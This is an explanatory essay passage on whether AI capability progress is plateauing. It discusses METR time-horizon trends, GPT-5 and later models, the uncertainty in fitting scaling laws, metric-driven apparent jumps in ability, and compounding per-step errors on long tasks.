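This mostly affects models from around the time of GPT-4, whose horizons were between 2 and 15 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They also estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it to human time, and after rescaling, their estimates almost exactly matched METR's published horizons. METR's trend is therefore a good record of ability on these tasks. The conversion into minutes of human work is less trustworthy, and nobody knows whether the curve stays straight for tasks longer than METR's.

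The task lengths are also uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes how METR paid people extra for finishing faster than everyone else, which pushes the measured times down. Leaving out failed attempts also lowers them, because a person who fails might have needed much longer to finish.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with this uncertainty included. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

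If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, a rise in time horizon from 1 hour to 16 becomes a rise from 2 hours to 32, which is still four doublings. An error changes the doubling time only if it affects long tasks by a different factor than short ones. ErnestScribbler suggests one such error, which the public data cannot test. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger programmers, it has underestimated the length of the long tasks most, and the true growth is faster than the published trend.

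### GPT-5 and the plateau claim of August 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and many people took it as evidence that progress was ending. Gary Marcus called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". In The New Yorker, the computer scientist Cal Newport asked what would follow if AI did not get much better than this.

GPT-5 was only a modest improvement on o3. On Epoch AI's index, it scored 3 points above o3 and 1 point above o3-pro, a version of o3 that uses more computation on each answer. According to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, METR gave GPT-5 a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, compared with 1 hour 32 minutes for o3. But o3 was less than four months old, and GPT-5 was almost exactly on the long-run trend. If horizons had kept doubling every 210 days, the long-run average at the time, a model released on GPT-5's date would have reached 2 hours 14 minutes.

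Epoch AI compared the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 with the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. It could not use the same benchmarks for both, because models released before GPT-5 had already reached the top of those on which GPT-3 had a meaningful score. For example, o3 scored 93% on the exam questions of MMLU, and o4-mini scored 99% on HumanEval, a programming test. For each step, Epoch AI instead chose widely cited benchmarks of the time on which the older model had done poorly. Scores rose dramatically in both steps.

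That method is biased, because researchers tend to talk about the benchmarks on which models are improving. The time horizons make a better comparison. GPT-4's horizon was 36 times GPT-3's and came about 33 months later, which is a doubling every 6.4 months. GPT-5's was 25 times GPT-4's and came about 29 months later, which is a doubling every 6.2 months. There is no sign of a slowdown, though the exact figures are doubtful because GPT-4's horizon lies inside Nguyen and Fithian's flat region.

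GPT-5 looked like a plateau mainly because OpenAI had already released most of the improvement since GPT-4 under other names, such as o1 and o3. A user who went straight from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would have noticed a huge difference, while a user of o3 saw a small one.

The disappointment was more reasonable when it was aimed at the boldest forecasts. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) had thought horizons could plausibly reach 8 hours by August 2025, as companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning. Progress was instead about 50% faster than the historical rate, without any very large jump. β-redex, commenting on METR's result, wrote that a model with eight times GPT-5's horizon was unlikely that year. This was correct, as the longest horizon at the end of 2025 was about 5 hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Two months later, Opus 4.6 reached about 12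 hours.

### One speed-up or two

Progress may have sped up in 2024 because of reinforcement learning. If it sped up again in 2026, the cause might be AI systems that help to build their successors, which would be more worrying. On 5 November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on unusual access to the company. According to Newsroom America, it found that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic.

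Readers can check little of this. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR was able to publish a chart of Anthropic's capability index, on which the steeper line rises by 29 points a year. That is roughly double the slope of about 13.6 points a year that Anthropic had earlier fitted to its models up to Opus 4.6.

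nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer, disputed the cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on the forum LessWrong. On this account, the speed-up of 2024 was really OpenAI's. Its models came to dominate the top of Epoch AI's index, so the industry's trend and OpenAI's trend were almost the same for a while. Anthropic's models did not speed up in 2024. They did so in late 2025, also by a factor of about two. The frontier did not double its speed twice and end up four times as fast. Each company sped up once, and nostalgebraist suggests that the cause was the same both times, the adoption of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Nobody had credited coding agents with the 2024 speed-up, because the agents of the time were too weak.

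Epoch AI's scores support the first half of this argument. OpenAI's score rose by about 4.5 points a year from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, and by about 18 points a year from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Anthropic's rose by about 11 points a year from Claude 2 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and by about 14 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Opus 4.5 in November 2025. A slope calculated from only two models is imprecise, but the contrast is large.

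The explanation for Anthropic's later speed-up is weaker. By February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could already reason at length, and the Sonnet models had gained 10 points with no change in loss. Anthropic was evidently gaining a lot from the later stages of training well before its trend steepened. nostalgebraist could answer that this was reinforcement learning on a smaller scale, but Anthropic has not published the figures that would show whether that is right.

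Pretraining is another possible cause of the acceleration. Mythos Preview, from April 2026, had a much lower loss than the Sonnet models of early 2025, and Anthropic placed it 5.8 points above its old trend line. Opus 4.7, released after it, was back within a point of the line. If AI assistance had sped up all of Anthropic's work, Opus 4.7 should have benefited too, unless most of the research behind it came earlier. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a single jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well. AI assistance, or anything else that acts continuously, would then have to explain only that smaller increase in slope, not a doubling.

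A change of training method should raise the slope once, whereas AI assistance should raise it repeatedly, as each model becomes a better researcher than the last. There have been too few models since April to tell from the scores so far which account is right.

### Why the indices missed the break in loss

Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's loss fell about seven times faster after February 2026, but neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's own capability index shows a matching acceleration. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-4.5 scored 10 points above GPT-4o with a loss 0.028 lower. At that ratio, the 2026 rate of 0.156 a year would add about 56 points a year, nearly four times the index's pace since 2024. One pair of models is a poor basis for this estimate, but some acceleration should have been visible.

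On 5 December 2026, METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed an explanation, which Techkoll summarises. Models differ in how well they predict text and in how well they use additional output tokens, for example in long written reasoning. Both indices let models write as much as they need, so improving at either raises the score. The balance between the two has varied over time in OpenAI's models. Better use of tokens could have raised the scores in 2024 and 2025 while loss stood still, and lower loss could have become the main cause of the rise in 2026.

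The researchers present this as a hypothesis, in a format that METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports. It explains the first period well, since GPT-4o, o1 and o3 are what one would expect if it were true. The second period is harder to explain, because for the total to keep rising at the same rate, gains from using tokens must have shrunk at about the time gains from pretraining grew. That could happen if OpenAI moved staff and chips to pretraining, but the indices may also be too imprecise at the top to show an acceleration.

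Tests without written reasoning could help settle the question, because they remove most of the benefit of using tokens well. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* found that horizons measured this way have doubled about once a year since 2019. GPT-5.5, its example of a leading model, has about the same pretraining loss as GPT-4.5, so it came too early to show the effect of a lower loss. If the METR researchers are right, GPT-6.2 Astra should be well above that trend.

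## Statistical tests for a plateau

It is hard to judge whether GPT-6.2 Astra has risen above an older trend, because a trend is a curve fitted to a limited number of noisy points, and several curves usually fit those points about equally well. Some of these curves may flatten soon and others may not.

### Telling a floor from a power law

Suppose a laboratory has trained three models, with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute. One researcher thinks the loss follows a pure power law and will keep falling towards zero. Another thinks it is approaching a floor of 1.0:

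- Pure power law: L = 3.0·x^(−0.05)
- Power law with a floor: L = 1.0 + 2.0·x^(−0.0795)

| Compute | Pure power law | With a floor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.000 | 3.000 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.674 | 2.665 | 0.008 |
| 100 | 2.383 | 2.387 | 0.004 |
| 10,000 | 1.893 | 1.962 | 0.07 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.504 | 1.667 | 0.16 |

Between 1 and 100 units, the two curves differ by less than 0.01. If the loss varies by about that much from one training run to the next, the three models give almost no reason to prefer either curve. At 10,000 units the gap is seven times the noise, so a single good run would be enough to choose between them.

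The two curves differ much more in compute than in loss. The first reaches a loss of 1.50 with a million units of compute, while the second needs 34 million. Reaching a loss of 1.0 would take about 3.5 billion units on the first curve, and no amount would be enough on the second.

The laboratory would do better to use its compute on a wider range, where the curves differ more, than to train each small model many times and average out the noise. Repeated training might in principle reveal a gap of 0.008, but nobody knows the true formula to within 0.3%, so a gap that small could mean that both formulas are slightly wrong.

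The Kaplan and Chinchilla scaling laws are a real pair of curves like this. *a quick note on ai scaling asymptotes*, a short LessWrong post, rewrites the two formulas so that readers can compare them directly. Kaplan's compute law has an exponent of 0.050 and no floor. The Chinchilla formula has a floor, and the loss above it shrinks with an exponent of about 0.151. The two teams used different text and training settings, so the choice of formula explains only part of the difference.

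Forecasts of continued growth have a similar weakness, because the early part of an S-curve looks exponential. An exponential that starts at 1 and doubles every period reaches 32 after five periods, while an S-curve with the same start and initial growth rate but a ceiling of 1,000 reaches 31. After ten periods they are at 1,024 and 506, and after twelve at 4,096 and 804. The percentage by which the S-curve falls short of the exponential is roughly the percentage of its ceiling that it has reached, so the early points contain almost no information about where the ceiling is.

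METR's time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, had a range so wide that a horizon at half its trend value could easily have gone unnoticed. Extending the trend by several more doublings means assuming that no ceiling is near. Every exponential does end, but we can't infer from that when this one will.

### How fits go wrong

Even several hundred training runs may not be enough to estimate a loss floor precisely. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to the losses of over 400 models and estimated the irreducible loss at 1.69 nats. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI recovered 240 of those runs from a published chart by reading the position and colour of each dot. They fitted the same formula and got 1.82. For a model with a loss of 2.0, further scaling could remove 0.31 nats under the first estimate but only 0.18 under the second, about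 40% less.

Two small mistakes explain most of the discrepancy. Hoffmann's team averaged the fitting errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made their fitting program stop before it found the best values. They also rounded one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the paper, which raises the predicted penalty for limited text by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

Stopping early also made the results look far too certain. The paper gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that sets the best model size. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an estimate this precise would take about 600,000 training runs. Their own estimate of the exponent was 0.51, with a standard error of 0.02. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) read the same chart more precisely and also found that the range should be more than forty times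 wider.

The main finding, that model size and training text should grow together, still held despite the mistakes because the other two methods in the Chinchilla paper supported it. The original formula gave an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself was trained on 20. The corrected formula gives about 20, which resolves the contradiction.

Forecasts can differ widely even when nobody has made a mistake. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) developed a search method that can bound the predictions of every curve that fits nearly as well as the best one. On an artificial dataset, they found two curves with fitting errors within 1% of the minimum. At 300 times the largest amount of compute in the data, the curves' predictions of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 75.

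They also examined four real sets of training runs. For each, they fitted a curve in the standard way, then looked for the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves that fitted at least as well. The two curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set. Some of this spread comes from poor fitting, since the standard fits had errors 2% to 180% above the minimum. These figures also describe the extremes, and a typical forecast should be closer to the truth. But a single line drawn from small runs to a model 300 times larger still leaves out a lot of uncertainty, whether or not the line flattens.

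Researchers also choose different formulas, training settings and fitting methods. *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of scaling-law research by Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), warns that each choice can change a study's conclusions.

### Curves that change direction

All these formulas assume that a single power law holds over the whole range. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that lets the slope change. With one change, or break, it is:

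y = a + b·x^(−c₀)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁·f)

Here y is the error, x is the scale and a is the floor. The break comes at x = d. Well below d, the last factor is close to 1, so the removable error shrinks with exponent c₀. Well above d, the last factor is close to (x/d)^(−c₁), so the exponent becomes c₀ + c₁. The constant f sets how sharply the exponent changes.

If c₀ is zero, the error stays flat until the scale reaches d and then falls. A researcher whose largest model is below d will see a plateau. With more breaks, the formula can also describe errors that rise before falling again, which an ordinary power law cannot do.

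With enough breaks, the formula can fit almost any smooth curve, so a good fit is weak evidence for it. Caballero and colleagues therefore tested it on larger scales that they had left out of the fit. Of the five formulas compared, it gave the best forecast on 69% of image tasks and 75% of language tasks, against 14% and 10% for the runners-up.

But the team mostly fitted the formula to data from around the break. When they trained small Transformers to add four-digit numbers, the error began to fall much faster at about 415 training examples. They could forecast the rest of the curve only if they included results from runs with at least 720 examples. The formula described a break well once it had begun, but did not predict one beforehand. Data from before a break cannot rule out later improvement or a later plateau.

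### Task scores are less regular than loss

Most claims of a plateau are about test scores, which follow simple curves less often than loss does. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Only 18 of them (39%) had scores that improved with falling loss in a way that a simple formula could describe. On the other 28, models got worse with scale, improved and then declined, jumped suddenly, improved very noisily or showed no trend.

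A forecaster who extends a straight line on a randomly chosen task will often be wrong. But some of the 28 hard-to-predict tasks (61% of the total) still showed large gains, so scaling did not fail on all of them. These results also come from one study, and a second study found different patterns on some of the same tasks. On a common-sense test, for example, scores rose and fell in one study but improved smoothly in the other.

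Lourie and colleagues also found a false plateau. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study's models showed no trend because they covered too narrow a range of losses, while the other study's models clearly improved. The three small models had the same problem, but with loss instead of scores.

The text used to measure loss also matters. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, models trained on one collection of web text looked better than models trained on another when researchers measured loss on web pages, but worse when they measured it on code. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes evidence that loss predicts ability well when the training text stays the same, even if the model's size, architecture and tokeniser change. OpenAI's training text almost certainly changed between 2022 and 2026, so its chart of loss on code is a less reliable guide to other abilities.

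### How the metric shapes the curve

In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many apparent jumps in ability come from how researchers score the answers. Their main example, which the philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin describe in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (2024), is arithmetic in GPT models. The models seemed to become good at it suddenly when only a completely correct answer counted. The same models improved gradually when the score measured how many changes were needed to correct the answer. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced apparent jumps in image networks by choosing a suitable metric.

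The table shows why this happens, assuming that a model is equally likely to get each step of a task right and that one mistake makes the answer wrong.

| Accuracy per step | Chance of getting ten steps right | Number of steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 1 |
| 70% | 2.8% | 1.9 |
| 90% | 35% | 6.6 |
| 99% | 90% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 693 |

The model improves throughout, but its score on the ten-step test barely moves as accuracy per step rises from 50% to 70%, which can look as if it has learned nothing. The score then rises steeply and flattens again near 100%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which an underlying score rises steadily with the logarithm of scale but the test reports only whether that score has passed a threshold. The reported result stays at 0 until the score reaches the threshold, then jumps to 1.

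There are at least three replies to Schaeffer:

- Some jumps remain under gradual metrics. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measured the probability that models gave to the correct answer on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam. It still improved abruptly once the pretraining loss fell below a certain level.
- The definition of a jump may be too strict. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, points out that scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from four successively larger models would not count as a jump under Schaeffer's criterion. It also lists tasks, including modular arithmetic, on which changing the metric did not remove the discontinuity.
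- Averages can hide jumps. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models on addition several times, changing only the random starting conditions. The results fell into separate clusters even with a gradual metric.

The third reply also matters for claims of a plateau, because if some runs of a given size succeed and others fail, a laboratory that can afford only one run may conclude that the size doesn't work when the run was just unlucky. All-or-nothing scoring creates some jumps but can't explain all of them. Low scores on a test scored this way are weak evidence that a model has stopped learning.

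### Small errors and long tasks

The last column of the table comes from Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. If each step succeeds with probability p, the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. Setting this equal to one half and solving for n gives:

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

A model with 99% accuracy per step completes a 69-step task half the time, and a model with 99.9% accuracy completes a 693-step task half the time. On a test of single steps, this improvement is only 0.9 points and looks like a plateau, even though the model can now handle tasks ten times as long.

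When p is close to 1, the task length n is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. The length grows only as fast as the error rate shrinks. If the error rate fell with compute to the power −0.05, a thousand times the compute would lengthen tasks by only 41%. If the error rate stayed at 1%, tasks would stay at 69 steps. The formula shows how a real improvement can look small, but it does not predict that the improvement will continue.

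The formula also assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one. Sinha and colleagues tested this by having models keep a running total. In each turn, the model got a word, looked up its value in a list and added it to the total. Nearly all the models did the first step almost perfectly, but even the best one in this experiment fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per step, it would have taken 69 turns to fall that far.

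Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because the text grew longer and partly because of earlier mistakes. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the history, the models made more mistakes in later turns. Very large models handled a long, error-free history well, but errors in the history still made them less accurate. Models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

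Errors can also depend on one another, since a model can correct earlier mistakes. If it corrects nine out of ten, its effective error rate falls to a tenth. Steps in real work differ in difficulty, and a model that cannot do one of them will fail the whole task, however reliable it is on the others.

In a final test, models had to add up a long list in one turn. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, these results would correspond to per-step accuracies of about 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.81%. A short test could hardly have distinguished the three models. Adding up numbers is a very narrow skill, though, and Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

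### Poor returns that are reliable

Toby Ord's general argument against scaling does not depend on a plateau. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), he accepts that the scaling laws hold and argues that they show how bad the returns are. If accuracy means 1 divided by the loss, the compute needed under Kaplan's law grows with the 20th power of accuracy, so halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as its predecessor. Ord writes that in most fields, people would expect a visible improvement from 70 times the resources, and a method that kept needing such increases would look like a failure.

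The 20th power, however, depends on treating the whole loss as removable. With the Chinchilla exponent of 0.151, halving the removable part takes about 100 times as much compute. That is still a large increase for a halving, but the figure depends heavily on where the floor is, which nobody knows.

Ord also argues that better algorithms reduce the compute needed by a constant factor without changing the slope. Gundlach and colleagues' results support this for most improvements since 2017, but the Transformer is an important exception.

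The best general argument for scaling is compatible with most of this, and Ord himself gives a version of it. Spending started so low that companies could multiply it thousands of times, and the results were predictable enough to justify the risk. The value of a model may also rise much faster than its technical scores. A company might pay little for a system that completes 69 steps and a great deal for one that completes 693. Scaling can then be a good investment despite reliably poor technical returns, until the money, chips or data run out.

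The two sides can therefore agree about the curve and disagree about how much the next point on it is worth. Ord, like Pesenti in 2019, predicts rapidly rising costs. His argument is not evidence that models are about to stop improving.

### Forecasts that could fail

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin separate two versions of the scaling hypothesis. The weak version is that loss falls with compute as a power law. They consider this easy to test but uninteresting, since people care about loss only because of what it may imply about ability. The strong version is that new abilities appear unexpectedly as the loss falls. They argue that this cannot be falsified, because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when. Supporters can count any new ability as a success and ask for a larger model when none appears.

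This is a fair criticism of the strong version as usually stated. A supporter can answer it by naming a task, a score and an amount of compute before training begins. The weak version is harder to test than Rushing and Gomez-Lavin suggest, because curves with and without a floor may both fit a limited range of data. Sceptics can make untestable claims too. For example, "Scale will never produce real understanding" can't be tested until the person claiming it says what a system with real understanding could do.

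The writer nostalgebraist came much closer to a testable forecast in *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021). The post agrees with enthusiasts that loss will keep falling and that a perfect language model would have a large share of all human abilities. It disputes that the models will get smarter fast enough to matter. In nostalgebraist's view, a larger model mostly does more reliably what a small one can already do some of the time. The post predicts that:

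- larger language models will be "highly impactful, but banal"
- they will not be smart in any way that GPT-3, or even GPT-2, was not
- they will remain worse at abstract reasoning than at other things, and "little will come of it"
- GPT-4 will still contradict itself in stories, for example by killing a character and bringing him back without explanation, but less often than GPT-3.

The last prediction was almost certain to come true, since it allows any error rate between zero and GPT-3's. The prediction about reasoning could more easily fail, and it did fail as a forecast of what language models would achieve. Their progress in mathematics alone refutes "little will come of it". But much of that progress came from reinforcement learning and long written reasoning, while the post was about making models larger. Leading models still manage only short tasks without written reasoning, so the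 narrower claim about size was more accurate than the broad one.

The post is an unfinished draft from July 2021. nostalgebraist published it that November with a note at the top that some of its claims no longer seemed right. One addendum gives evidence against the claim that abilities hardly ever appear suddenly. In early results from BIG-Bench, performance jumped at around 100 billion parameters on two of the four examples shown.

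The post also warned that a test can fail to reveal a model's abilities. With a few examples in its prompt, GPT-3 did about as well on many tasks as a fine-tuned BERT 500 times smaller. nostalgebraist thought that either the extra size had achieved remarkably little or prompting was a poor way to measure GPT-3. The scores alone could not show which explanation was right.

### Plateaus that were real

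People still discuss the doubts of 2018 because the doubters turned out to be wrong about language models. If deep learning had stalled, the same remarks would now seem obvious, and few people would quote them. So a collection of famous mistaken plateau claims can't show how often such claims are mistaken. Looking for plateaus that lasted corrects some of this bias.

Models that count word sequences are the clearest case of a plateau. A five-word model predicts each word from the four before it. With unlimited text, its loss would approach, but never fall below, the uncertainty that remains about the next word when only those four are known. This floor follows from the model's design, so establishing it doesn't require fitting a curve. A longer window would lower the floor, but the counts soon become too sparse to use. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^20 possible five-word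 sequences, and almost all are missing from any real text.

Some abilities also get worse as models get larger, which researchers call inverse scaling. nostalgebraist's post suggests one reason to expect this. A language model learns to continue a text as its writer would, mistakes included, so a better model may reproduce a common error more faithfully. In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, larger models were, if anything, more likely to make new errors after their own earlier ones.

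Even a decline may be temporary. *Small-Scale Experiments* notes that some tasks show U-shaped scaling, in which performance falls and later recovers. A list of inverse-scaling tasks can therefore become outdated as models grow.

These cases show that not every plateau gives way to more compute. They also show that a claim of a lasting plateau is convincing when someone has identified a cause that more of the same input cannot remove. The five-word model has such a cause, but usually no one has identified one for a flat stretch of benchmark scores.

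We can't use the published record to estimate how likely the next plateau claim is to be right. Researchers drop many methods after a few disappointing small experiments and never publish the results, so nobody knows how many of those methods would have recovered at a larger scale. The same gap makes forecasts of continued progress look more reliable, because the methods whose scaling curves became famous are the ones that kept working.

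The 46 tasks that Lourie and colleagues examined are a better sample in one respect, since they were established tests rather than famous successes or failures. But they only measure how regularly scores improve. To find out how often people are right when they announce a limit, someone would have to collect every such announcement from a given year, including the forgotten ones, and check each against what happened later.
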